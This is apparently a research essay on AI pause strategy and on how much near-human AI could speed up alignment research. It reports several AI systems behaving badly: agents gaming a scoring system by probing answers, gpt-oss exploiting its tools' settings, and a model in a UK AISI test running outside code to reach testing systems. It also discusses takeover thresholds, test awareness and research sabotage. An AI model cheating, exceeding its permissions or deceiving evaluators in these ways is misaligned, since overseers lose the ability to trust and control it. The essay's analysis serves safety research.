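*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI paper, favors a global halt but lists among its drawbacks that it is not a complete strategy. Supporters of Plan A make this one of their main criticisms. MIRI's draft describes in detail how to stop, but its account of the final stage, in which superintelligence is built safely, is little more than that the world applies the solutions it has found by then.

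Raemon didn't think Plan A had much more of an exit than MIRI's draft, which creates a body that can change the rules and could approve new systems once developers brought it credible safety cases. He saw no use in specifying more now, since the people making the decision would know more by then. Larsen replied that approving new systems one at a time would be very like Plan A. He still objected that the draft slows practical research on current kinds of AI, the research he expects to produce convincing safety cases. Larsen has the better argument on this point. The draft gives governments a procedure for ending the halt, but whether they would ever have good grounds to use it depends on how much alignment research can achieve without stronger models.

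Raemon also argued that a shutdown doesn't have to end in a sudden rush, because governments that can choose the pace of development now can choose a slow one after the halt. This is correct if the agreement lasts that long, so the disagreement about governments applies here too. The halt would also use up time. If a project had exactly ten years, halted for four and then took five, as in Plan A, to reach top-expert level, it would have about one year left at that level instead of five. Advocates of Plan S mostly avoid this problem because they don't accept ten years as the limit.

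## Why might time near the danger threshold be worth more than time now?

If a project has only ten years, an early halt uses up years it could have spent near the danger threshold. That matters only if a year there achieves more than a year now, which it might for two reasons. More capable systems can do more of the alignment research. They are also more useful to study, because they have problems that weaker systems lack. A system could be useful in one of these ways and not the other. Researchers could learn a great deal from studying a system whose work they would never trust. They could also have a system that does excellent work on vaccines but teaches them nothing about misalignment.

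Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, guesses that a pause is plausibly ten times as valuable once AI can help substantially with the problems people are pausing to solve. He was discussing what a good long-term future requires, which includes more than alignment.

### Two loops and a sweet spot

Carlsmith, who gives the fullest account of how AI could help, describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build better systems, which build their successors even faster. In the safety loop, people use the systems they can already handle to get better at making stronger systems safe, at judging risk, and at restraining AI development. They can then use stronger systems safely, which speeds up the safety work further.

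The project stays safe if the safety loop outpaces the capability loop or restrains it. In Carlsmith's bad case, AI does the capability research while alignment research is still limited by how fast people can work. A race-free project can avoid this by stopping capability growth, but that also limits the safety loop. During a hold, the project can run more copies of its AI systems and learn to use them better, but it can't give safety work to a smarter system. The capability level at which it stops therefore largely determines how good its AI researchers will be for years.

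Carlsmith calls the best place to stop the "sweet spot". Systems in this range can radically improve people's ability to handle AI safely, if people can get them to do the work, but they can't overpower the safeguards and disempower humanity. The top of the range is roughly the danger threshold for an AI takeover, and better safeguards raise it. The bottom depends on the task, because AI may be able to help governments negotiate and verify an agreement before it can do much alignment research.

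Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone". Systems there could disempower humanity, and people depend on them choosing not to. The danger grows as the systems gain more and easier ways to take over, and as fewer copies need to cooperate to do it. A project that has misjudged its systems' aims can probably survive the mistake in the sweet spot but may not in the spicy zone.

If a project can hold back for only a limited time, this is an argument for saving that time for the sweet spot. Carlsmith doesn't find it decisive, because an early pause might make a later one easier by giving governments practice and working inspection systems, and because people may not believe a developer who promises to slow down at the last moment. Davidson worries instead that people who see an early pause produce nothing useful will refuse the next one.

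There may be no sweet spot where systems are very useful but not yet dangerous, because they may become dangerous first. The sweet spot may also be so narrow that developers pass through it in weeks, or people may fail to get good safety work out of systems capable of doing it. Having no rivals helps mainly with the problem of narrowness, since the project can stop inside the sweet spot if it can tell when it is there.

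John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that its categories describe what people say about the problem more than the problem itself. He also pointed out that the most capable AI a company could handle if it did everything right may be far stronger than the most capable AI it will handle safely in practice. He doubts that any company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field. This criticism seems fair, and it means a project should judge its sweet spot by how its staff actually behave.

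### Will AI be useful before it is dangerous?

The case for waiting depends on AI becoming very useful for alignment research before it becomes very dangerous. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that the evidence mostly points to this order. He made this argument to support a different claim, that good management matters more than the length of a pause. Kwa would prefer one year under Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, to three years under a typical AI company head, because AI systems would do most of the research and managers would have to decide which systems to trust.

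According to Kwa, models were improving quickly at research skills such as programming and mathematics, while their ability to sabotage work in secret and their misbehavior, such as cheating on tasks, were growing more slowly. Nobody had found a scaling law for misalignment, a regular pattern in which it gets worse as capability rises. Kwa thought that both misalignment and the ability to sabotage would have to jump suddenly for AI to be seriously dangerous by the time it doubled the speed of research. Kwa conceded that alignment tests were poor, that benchmarks for research taste (a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) were not very good either, and that models might in any given year start reasoning in a form people can't read.

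Kwa also listed ways to be wrong:

- Pausing early might cost little.
- AI might become a serious risk before it speeds up research much, although Kwa thought the evidence had mostly ruled this out.
- Alignment research might have to stay with people because its results are harder to verify.
- Heads of AI companies might turn out to be good at managing safety research.
- Governments might find it easy to pause indefinitely once the danger was obvious.

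A race-free project already has some of what this list describes, since it can pause early without being overtaken and extend the pause if it needs more time. Kwa's case for using strong systems is therefore weaker for such a project than for the short pause Kwa had in mind. Some figures Kwa made up as an illustration show how much this could matter. They give the research speed and annual risk of existential catastrophe for three successive systems. The last two columns show what it would take to do as much research as people alone would do in a century.

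| System | Research speed | Risk per year | Time needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10 times | 0.2% | 10 years | About 2% |
| Middle | 20 times | 1% | 5 years | About 5% |
| Strongest | 40 times | 5% | 2.5 years | About 12% |

A project with two and a half years would need the strongest system to finish, while one with ten years could use the weakest and run about a sixth of the risk. This result depends on annual risk growing faster than speed, as it does here. If each step doubled the speed but raised the annual risk by only half, the strongest system would be the safest choice.

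One commenter replied to Kwa that AI will probably become dangerous first, and that present evidence doesn't support either view. The commenter argued that although today's models aren't dangerous, this doesn't show whether a model able to double the speed of research on aligning superintelligence would be dangerous.

The reply is right that danger could arrive abruptly. A model with no chance of escaping gives little evidence about what it would do if it had one. But the reply shouldn't dismiss the trends altogether. By METR's estimates, AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, though the catastrophic risk from the company's models was still low in mid-July. So AI can apparently contribute a lot to AI research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. It may not contribute as much to alignment research, where good results are harder to recognize.

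### What has happened to the trends since?

Some newer results support Kwa. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how often models declined to continue when given a record of misaligned actions already under way. GPT-5.2 declined about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the results better than size did, which suggests safety training has improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 does better than Opus 4.7 on most of its alignment measures.

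Other results show that greater capability can make some models less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares smaller and larger models from the same family. In 12.5% of cases, OpenAI's gpt-oss was safe at 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but unsafe at 120 billion. The larger version read its tools' source code and exploited settings it found there, while the smaller one used the tools as provided. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, by contrast, the larger model was safe where the smaller one failed in 16.2% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 1.2%.

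The gpt-oss result is worrying for anyone who hopes that models will become useful before they become dangerous, although these results don't amount to a scaling law for misalignment. Good researchers look closely at how their tools work, and the same habit helped gpt-oss find ways around its constraints.

The favorable results may also make the newer models look better behaved than they are, because a model that recognizes a test can behave better during it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that recognizing the tests partly explained the model's low rates of deception, Fortune (2025) reported. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes researchers becoming less optimistic after a string of incidents, chiefly a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, though their change of mood is weak evidence about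 a trend.

Kwa said it would be more telling if models' research taste stopped improving while their misbehavior became more frequent or more serious. Models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. Research taste may well be lagging, then, but one trial can't show that it has stopped improving.

A commenter who disagreed with Davidson had warned for years that AI may speed up science and programming long before it helps with the questions that matter most, such as those in philosophy and long-term strategy. Training works best where data are plentiful or feedback is quick and easy to get, and these two fields have neither. AI could even set them back by producing persuasive bad arguments. The commenter wanted to pause now and fix this first. Davidson replied that AI systems had so far been fairly good at both philosophy and strategy. If the commenter is right,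 a project could stop at a level where its systems are excellent at building better AI but poor at judging whether to build it.

### Stronger models as specimens

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that many of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that researchers may be unable to make progress on them without such systems. A model has to understand its situation fairly well before it can deceive people about it. Some safety methods also need capable models. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and researchers learn little if the systems argue badly. Anthropic builds frontier models, so this conclusion suits its business, but the essay acknowledges that safety research could speed the release of dangerous technology.

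However, lessons from weaker models may carry over to stronger ones. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that future systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones. If so, a project loses less by stopping early.

More capable models can also be harder to study. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has examined how growing capability could weaken oversight more generally. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews about auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. The best models to study are probably those capable enough to have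 the problems that matter but not yet good at hiding them.

### What would a pause after GPT-4 have missed?

In September 2023, six months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align pretty well. She thought a pause would keep researchers from improving their methods by seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Karnofsky thought researchers could still learn a huge amount from the models of the time. Davidson said in 2026 that a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have produced almost nothing useful.

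One partial test of these views is whether researchers could have made later findings with a 2023 model. One such finding is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations, though unevenly, as *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports experiments on a full-sized model and its smaller mini and nano versions. Training on either flawed trivia or flawed code made all three more harmful, and further training partly or fully reversed the change. The effect was stronger in larger models but also appeared in the smaller ones, so a 2023 model could probably have shown it if anyone had thought to run the experiment.

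The evidence on whether awareness of being tested grows with model size is more mixed. Researchers look for this awareness with a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applies probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and finds a signal that strengthens with size. Its main analysis leaves out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the pattern. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no single smooth relationship with size across 11 models, some of them from the Qwen family.

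None of the 15 models dates from 2023, but open models of similar sizes existed then, so researchers could probably have found some version of the signal. They could hardly have foreseen how much trouble it would cause. A probe shows that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, which is a much smaller problem than a model mentioning the test so often that an evaluator gives up.

A third finding comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), in which researchers repeatedly trained models on their own answers, produced with a harmless extra cue, the word "Excellent". With each round, the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. The increase grew steadily with size across models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the smallest model became less compliant, partly because it had complied more to begin with. The researchers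 think larger models change more because they respond more strongly to information in the prompt. Work on very small models alone would have missed the problem, but the larger models of 2023 might have shown it. This is the closest thing so far to the scaling law that Kwa said was missing, though it covers only one training method in one family of models.

In an AISI hacking test that had been set up wrongly and had no solution, a model kept trying to cheat. It wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. This took persistence and working code over many steps. A 2023 model such as GPT-4 might also have been inclined to cheat, but it would have got stuck long before reaching an outside server.

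Davidson's "almost nothing" therefore seems to understate what GPT-4 could have shown. Researchers could probably have found emergent misalignment, some internal sign of test awareness, and perhaps the effect of repeated self-training. But this conclusion relies on hindsight. People often think of an experiment only after a stronger model has behaved strangely, so researchers who had paused in 2023 might have spent years looking for the wrong things.

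Flaws that come from training seem to appear in fairly weak models, while flaws that take skill to act on appear only in strong ones. A project near the danger threshold has more reason to fear the second kind, so the specimen argument is reasonably strong. But it counts much less against an early stop today than it did in 2023, because current models already cheat over many steps and detect when people are testing them. To justify stopping at a higher capability level, a project would need to say which problems it still expects to find there.

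### Research that doesn't need stronger specimens

Researchers can do theoretical work on alignment without a strong model to examine, though they may need a stronger one to test their theories. Anthropic's essay says this work has a role but warns that theorists can fixate on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

Efforts to make people smarter don't need a more capable model either. Besides genetic enhancement, Carlsmith discusses whole brain emulation, which is running a detailed computer copy of a person's brain. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, so a well-funded project could greatly expand the field without training a new model. Stronger AI could speed up the work, but Carlsmith expects that slow biological experiments would still hold it back. He considers AIs that are good at alignment research the better bet, because he expects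 them to take less time to build and finds it plausible enough that people can make them safe.

The same goes for much of the preparation MIRI's draft lists, such as protecting infrastructure and planning for mass unemployment, and for developing faster diagnostic tests and better protective equipment against engineered diseases. AI labor would help with all of this, which is a reason to want capable systems, though not dangerous ones. But Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise as AI spreads the relevant skills, possibly faster than defenses improve, and he counts this as a reason to pause earlier.

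## How much would near-human AI speed up alignment research?

A project that builds near-human AI before stopping does so mainly to get help with alignment research, so whether this is worth the risks depends largely on how much the AI would help. The research speed-up is how many times faster a field advances with AI help than with people alone. At a speed-up of 3, one year brings as much progress as three years of unaided work.

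Many published figures that sound like research speed-ups measure something narrower. Some measure only coding speed. If a researcher spends a third of the week writing code and AI makes that three times as fast, the whole week's work goes only about 1.3 times as fast. Other figures count output per person, which can rise a lot when AI makes it easy to produce things nobody would have bothered to make before.

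In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt asks how much faster a company's staff would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Staff who work four times as fast would get much more done than four times as many staff, because large teams lose time to coordination. Research would speed up by less than four times in either case, because everyone would still share the same supply of chips for experiments.

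### The slow part sets the limit

Suppose AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone. A job that used to take one year now takes (1 − p) + p/k years, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of a year's work 50 times faster, that part shrinks from about 42 weeks to less than one. The other 20% still takes more than ten weeks, so the whole job takes about eleven, a speed-up of 4.6. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise the speed-up only to 5, while doubling the speed of the other 20% would raise it to 8.6.

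| Share of work AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. With cheap labor they could work differently, for instance by planning experiments more carefully and running fewer of them. Greenblatt uses a less restrictive formula, in which the speed of algorithmic research is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Ten times the labor with the same chips then makes research about 3.5 times as fast. Greenblatt also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make it 2 and 5 times as fast, and trusts this formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

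AI labor may not speed up alignment experiments much, because adding researchers doesn't shorten the time each experiment takes to run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, point out that some failures may appear only while an AI agent works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle for a race-free project than for today's companies, because once the project has stopped raising capability, it can give alignment researchers the chips that capability research had been using. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labor and ten times the chips together give ten times the progress.

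People also have to check results and choose questions. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI agents proposed 1,601 training methods, far more than a person could rerun. AI could also check results and choose questions, but people would then be trusting it with the decisions they most want to keep.

### Trials with programmers

The most direct way to measure AI's effect on people's work is a controlled trial that randomly decides who may use it. METR has run two such trials with programmers. Both measured work on open-source software, which serves here as a stand-in for alignment research.

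Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary of the first trial, from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 39%.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now cut the time per task by 18%, making them about 1.2 times as fast. For the newcomers, it cut the time by 4%. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

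METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also deterred people. This kind of trial becomes harder to run as AI improves.

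Other methods avoid that problem but introduce new ones. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, using 5,305 records of sessions in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, a programming agent. The estimated time savings per person ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These estimates cover only the tasks people chose to give to the agent, so they resemble k in the bottleneck formula and don't measure p.

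METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers, including researchers and PhD students. Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold a year later, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. According to *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026), the 349 respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier studies had judged their own productivity badly. The survey covers some research work but has no separate figure for alignment.

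### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic has published more than most AI companies about how much AI speeds up its own work, but its figures are hard to reconcile. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. The Decoder reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks that estimate is a little high. By the second quarter of 2026, each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

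METR (2026) suggests reasons why eight times as much code might be worth much less than eight times as much. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. It may speed people up 20-fold on code that has only 5 to 20% of the usual value. Researchers may also be writing code because they enjoy doing it with AI. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

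Greenblatt guessed in the spring that Anthropic's AI helped about as much as having staff work 1.55 times as fast, far below the fourfold figure. Greenblatt calculated that a true fourfold gain would make algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast. Better algorithms account for roughly two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress would take a 5.3-fold labor gain in Greenblatt's model and about an eightfold gain in the AI Futures Project's. Anthropic had suggested that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40-fold if it meant the fourfold figure. These estimates differ too much for anyone to convert a reported labor gain into a research speed-up with much confidence.

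METR estimates that Anthropic is now advancing about twice as fast, and it avoids the conversion by examining the models themselves. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The public evidence is mainly benchmark scores. The acceleration was between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on how the team analyzed the scores, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

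Anthropic's estimate is similar. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under 2x, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low.

AI's share of the acceleration is less certain. METR guesses about 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and that those chips explain part of the gain. The speed-up during a capability hold would therefore depend on how much the project spends on experiments as well as on how good its AI is.

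Cotra works backward from the doubling to the labor gain it would require. If larger training runs don't explain the doubling, algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast. In Cotra's model, labor and chips contribute about equally to that progress, so the labor gain must be roughly the square of this, or 4- to 9-fold. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the gain needed today to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

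All of these figures concern research that makes models more capable, which is again a stand-in for alignment research. If AI gave alignment researchers the same tenfold labor gain, and their research used labor and chips in the proportions Greenblatt assumes, alignment research would already be going about 3.5 times as fast. Nobody has shown that either condition holds, and Tadepalli's correction would lower the tenfold figure.

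### AI agents as alignment researchers

Two groups, both including Anthropic researchers, have tested AI on alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles supervising AI smarter than people. A weak model labels training examples and makes many mistakes. The task is to train a stronger model on those labels so that it does as well as it would have with correct labels. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 means the mistakes didn't hurt its performance.

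Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. This is a large improvement on a real alignment problem, but it isn't enough to calculate a speed-up, because nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97.

The agents' methods also didn't always work elsewhere. Of two that the team tested on new subjects, one worked in both mathematics and coding, and the other only in mathematics. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The team suspects that it applied the method badly.

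The agents cheated as well. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some found the correct answers by changing one at a time and watching the score. The researchers hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Wen and colleagues conclude that the hard part of alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing tests that agents can't exploit.

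Chen and colleagues ran broader experiments, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models, training for about half an hour per attempt. The best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96% for exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, with the other failures in between. They also improved behavior on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

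For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The price difference is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers received $150.

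The two studies differ on whether agents need people to set their direction. Wen and colleagues found that agents did better when each started with a different assigned direction. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting agents with a researcher's idea. In both studies, people chose the problem and how to score it, so the agents never had to decide what was worth studying.

Chen and colleagues also used one model to align a stronger one, which is closer to what a project would do during a hold. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the safety gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is good evidence that current AI can do days of useful alignment work with little human labor, but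 only on failures that people already know how to measure.

### Forecasts for near-human systems

None of this evidence comes from a near-human system. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) places the model well below the company's own researchers and engineers. Estimates of the speedup at the level where a hold would occur are therefore extrapolations.

*AI 2027* describes a 50-fold speed-up in research on algorithms from Agent-4. That figure may be too high for a near-human system, because Agent-4 already surpasses every human AI researcher. It also isn't an estimate for alignment research.

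Kokotajlo predicted to 80,000 Hours that a billion honest AI researchers working at 100 times human speed would finish alignment research in a few years. That workforce would nominally do 100 billion years of human work each year, so he must expect the researchers to spend most of their time waiting for something else or repeating what other copies have done.

The speed-up implied by his forecast depends on how long people alone would have needed. If "a few years" means three, the speed-up is tenfold if people would have needed 30 years and a hundredfold if they would have needed 300. He also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess and perhaps repeat training runs with a different design. Three such repeats of six months each would take a year and a half even if the research between them took no time.

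Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's effect on capability research. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, and the METR team hadn't expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic either. This is a reason to take large estimates of the speedup from near-human systems more seriously than a year ago, at least for similar work.

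A project deciding where to stop should also compare near-human AI with today's AI, not with people working alone, because it would still have today's models if it stopped now. If current AI already makes alignment research three times as fast and near-human AI would make it nine times as fast, a year of research with near-human AI would achieve as much as three years with current AI, not nine.

### Does alignment research gain less than capability research?

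The main reason to expect a smaller gain is that alignment results are harder to score. A team that wants a model to be better at mathematics can test it on thousands of problems with known answers, and so can an AI agent working alone. Anthropic, introducing the study by Chen and colleagues, calls it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research. The agents in the study did well on failures for which people had already built benchmarks. They have no score to improve when a failure is new, or so rare that nobody has written a test for it.

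Chen and colleagues expect this difference to grow. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to test. If the failures that matter in stronger models take days to appear, each test will take much longer, while much of capability research will keep its quick feedback. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, though they don't expect it to stop improving. Kokotajlo has a more basic concern, that a capable misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer needs to. In that case, no amount of testing would give researchers the feedback they need.

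The gain could also be larger. Wen and colleagues say that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If a shortage of people limits the field more than a shortage of chips does, extra AI labor is worth more there. In Greenblatt's formula, with ten times the labor, raising the labor exponent from 0.55 to 0.7 would increase the gain from 3.5-fold to 5-fold. If a solution to the problem that Wen and colleagues studied held for much stronger models, it might also help AI learn to do work that people can't score reliably.

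These arguments apply to different parts of the field. Suppose half of alignment research consists of problems with a usable score and half doesn't. If AI makes the first half 50 times faster, the whole field goes only about twice as fast. If AI also makes the other half three times faster, the total speedup is 5.7 times. The even split is invented, but with any similar split, a modest gain on the hard-to-score part would matter more.

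Current models can already do a good deal of the alignment research that can be scored automatically, for a few dollars an hour, and the bottleneck formula implies that making them faster at it would add little. The case for a race-free project continuing to near-human AI before it stops therefore depends mostly on whether stronger systems would be much better at work that can't be scored automatically, which neither study measured.

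## Can people check alignment research done by AI?

When no benchmark can score a piece of alignment research, somebody has to read it and decide whether it is right. AI systems can write research much faster than people can read it, so producing more of it helps only if people can pick out the good work.

An invented example shows how much the reviewers' accuracy matters. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 results, of which 50 are correct and useful. Reviewers accept 80% of the good results and, by mistake, 20% of the bad ones. They accept 40 good results and 190 bad ones, so only about one in six accepted results is good. Producing ten times as many results wouldn't change that proportion. If the reviewers accepted only 2% of the bad results, about two-thirds of what they accepted would be good. Mistakes are also more dangerous in alignment research than in most fields, because a project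 that believes a wrong result may build a system it can't control.

### Scores, experiments, proofs and arguments

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model flatters its users. Most natural science has no single number to improve, but scientists can test an explanation with a new experiment or check the mathematics. He calls the rest conceptual research. People judge it by thinking and arguing, and never get a known answer to compare their conclusions with. His examples outside AI include philosophy and speculation about the far future.

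The table lists proofs separately from experiments, although Carlsmith groups them together, because a computer can check a proof.

| Kind of work | Example from alignment | How people check it | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a score | Making a model less sycophantic on a benchmark | Run the benchmark | The model behaves differently elsewhere |
| Experiment | Finding which part of a network produces a behavior | Predict the result of a new experiment, then run it | Another explanation fits the same results |
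| Formal proof | Proving that monitoring software can't crash | Run a proof-checking program | The theorem leaves out something important |
| Conceptual argument | Arguing that a training method will still work on far stronger systems | Think and argue | The error shows only once the stronger system exists |

Carlsmith thinks that people have a good record of judging ordinary science and that much alignment research is ordinary science. He is less hopeful about conceptual work, where disagreements last much longer. A well-known example in alignment is the disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Yudkowsky has said that the effective altruism movement spent ten years arguing about which of them to believe. He considers both of them honest, and people still couldn't tell who was right. He doubts they would do better with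 an AI that might be lying.

Some work that people can judge only by argument becomes testable as models improve. In 2018, researchers proposed several ways of supervising strong AI, including debate between AI systems, but could do little to test them. They can now run experiments on some of these ideas. This is a reason to hold at a higher capability level, where more arguments could be tested. But at the end of the hold, the project would have to decide whether its methods will work on a superintelligence, and it can't fully test that before building one.

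### Honest mistakes and sabotage

Carlsmith gives two reasons why a system capable of good alignment research might not produce it. First, a system with no hidden aims may still do poor work. It may write what reviewers like to hear, exploit a flaw in how they grade, or produce something they don't know how to judge. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Second, a misaligned system that seeks power may sabotage the research or hold back its best work.

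Checking AI research works much better against honest mistakes than against deliberate deception. If the mistakes are honest, reviewers can examine a random sample closely and estimate how many errors remain in the rest. A deceptive system would put its errors where it expected nobody to look, so reviewers could infer less from the sample.

People also judge work by who produced it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory may trust it because professors wrote it, and researchers usually have good reason to think their colleagues are trying to get things right. With an AI system, they would have to get that evidence from its behavior in tests or from its internal activity, and a system trying to deceive them could distort the results. The less they can trust the system, the more thoroughly they have to check its work.

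Poor work may be a more common problem than deliberate sabotage in the systems a project would use during a hold. Carlsmith reports that John Wentworth, who is skeptical about automating alignment research, grants that the first hugely useful systems won't be plotting against people. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix unintentional failures, since the same failures spoil AI work in medicine, business and capability research. This reassures Carlsmith somewhat, but less so for conceptual alignment research, which he considers unusually hard to judge.

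If developers found that their systems would sabotage research, Carlsmith would first advise them to look for a different plan. As a stopgap, they might use such systems only for work that people can check very thoroughly, until they had built more trustworthy ones. A race-free project would rarely need this stopgap, because it could go back to weaker models and wait. Carlsmith accepts that a developer with a lot of time should probably go as far as it can with the labor it trusts most, which at first would be human labor.

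### How much correction does AI research need now?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested how well models do its own work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean it could hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment.

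*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports hand-graded results for six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models had the best result, reaching the level of a contractor when analyzing a data center.

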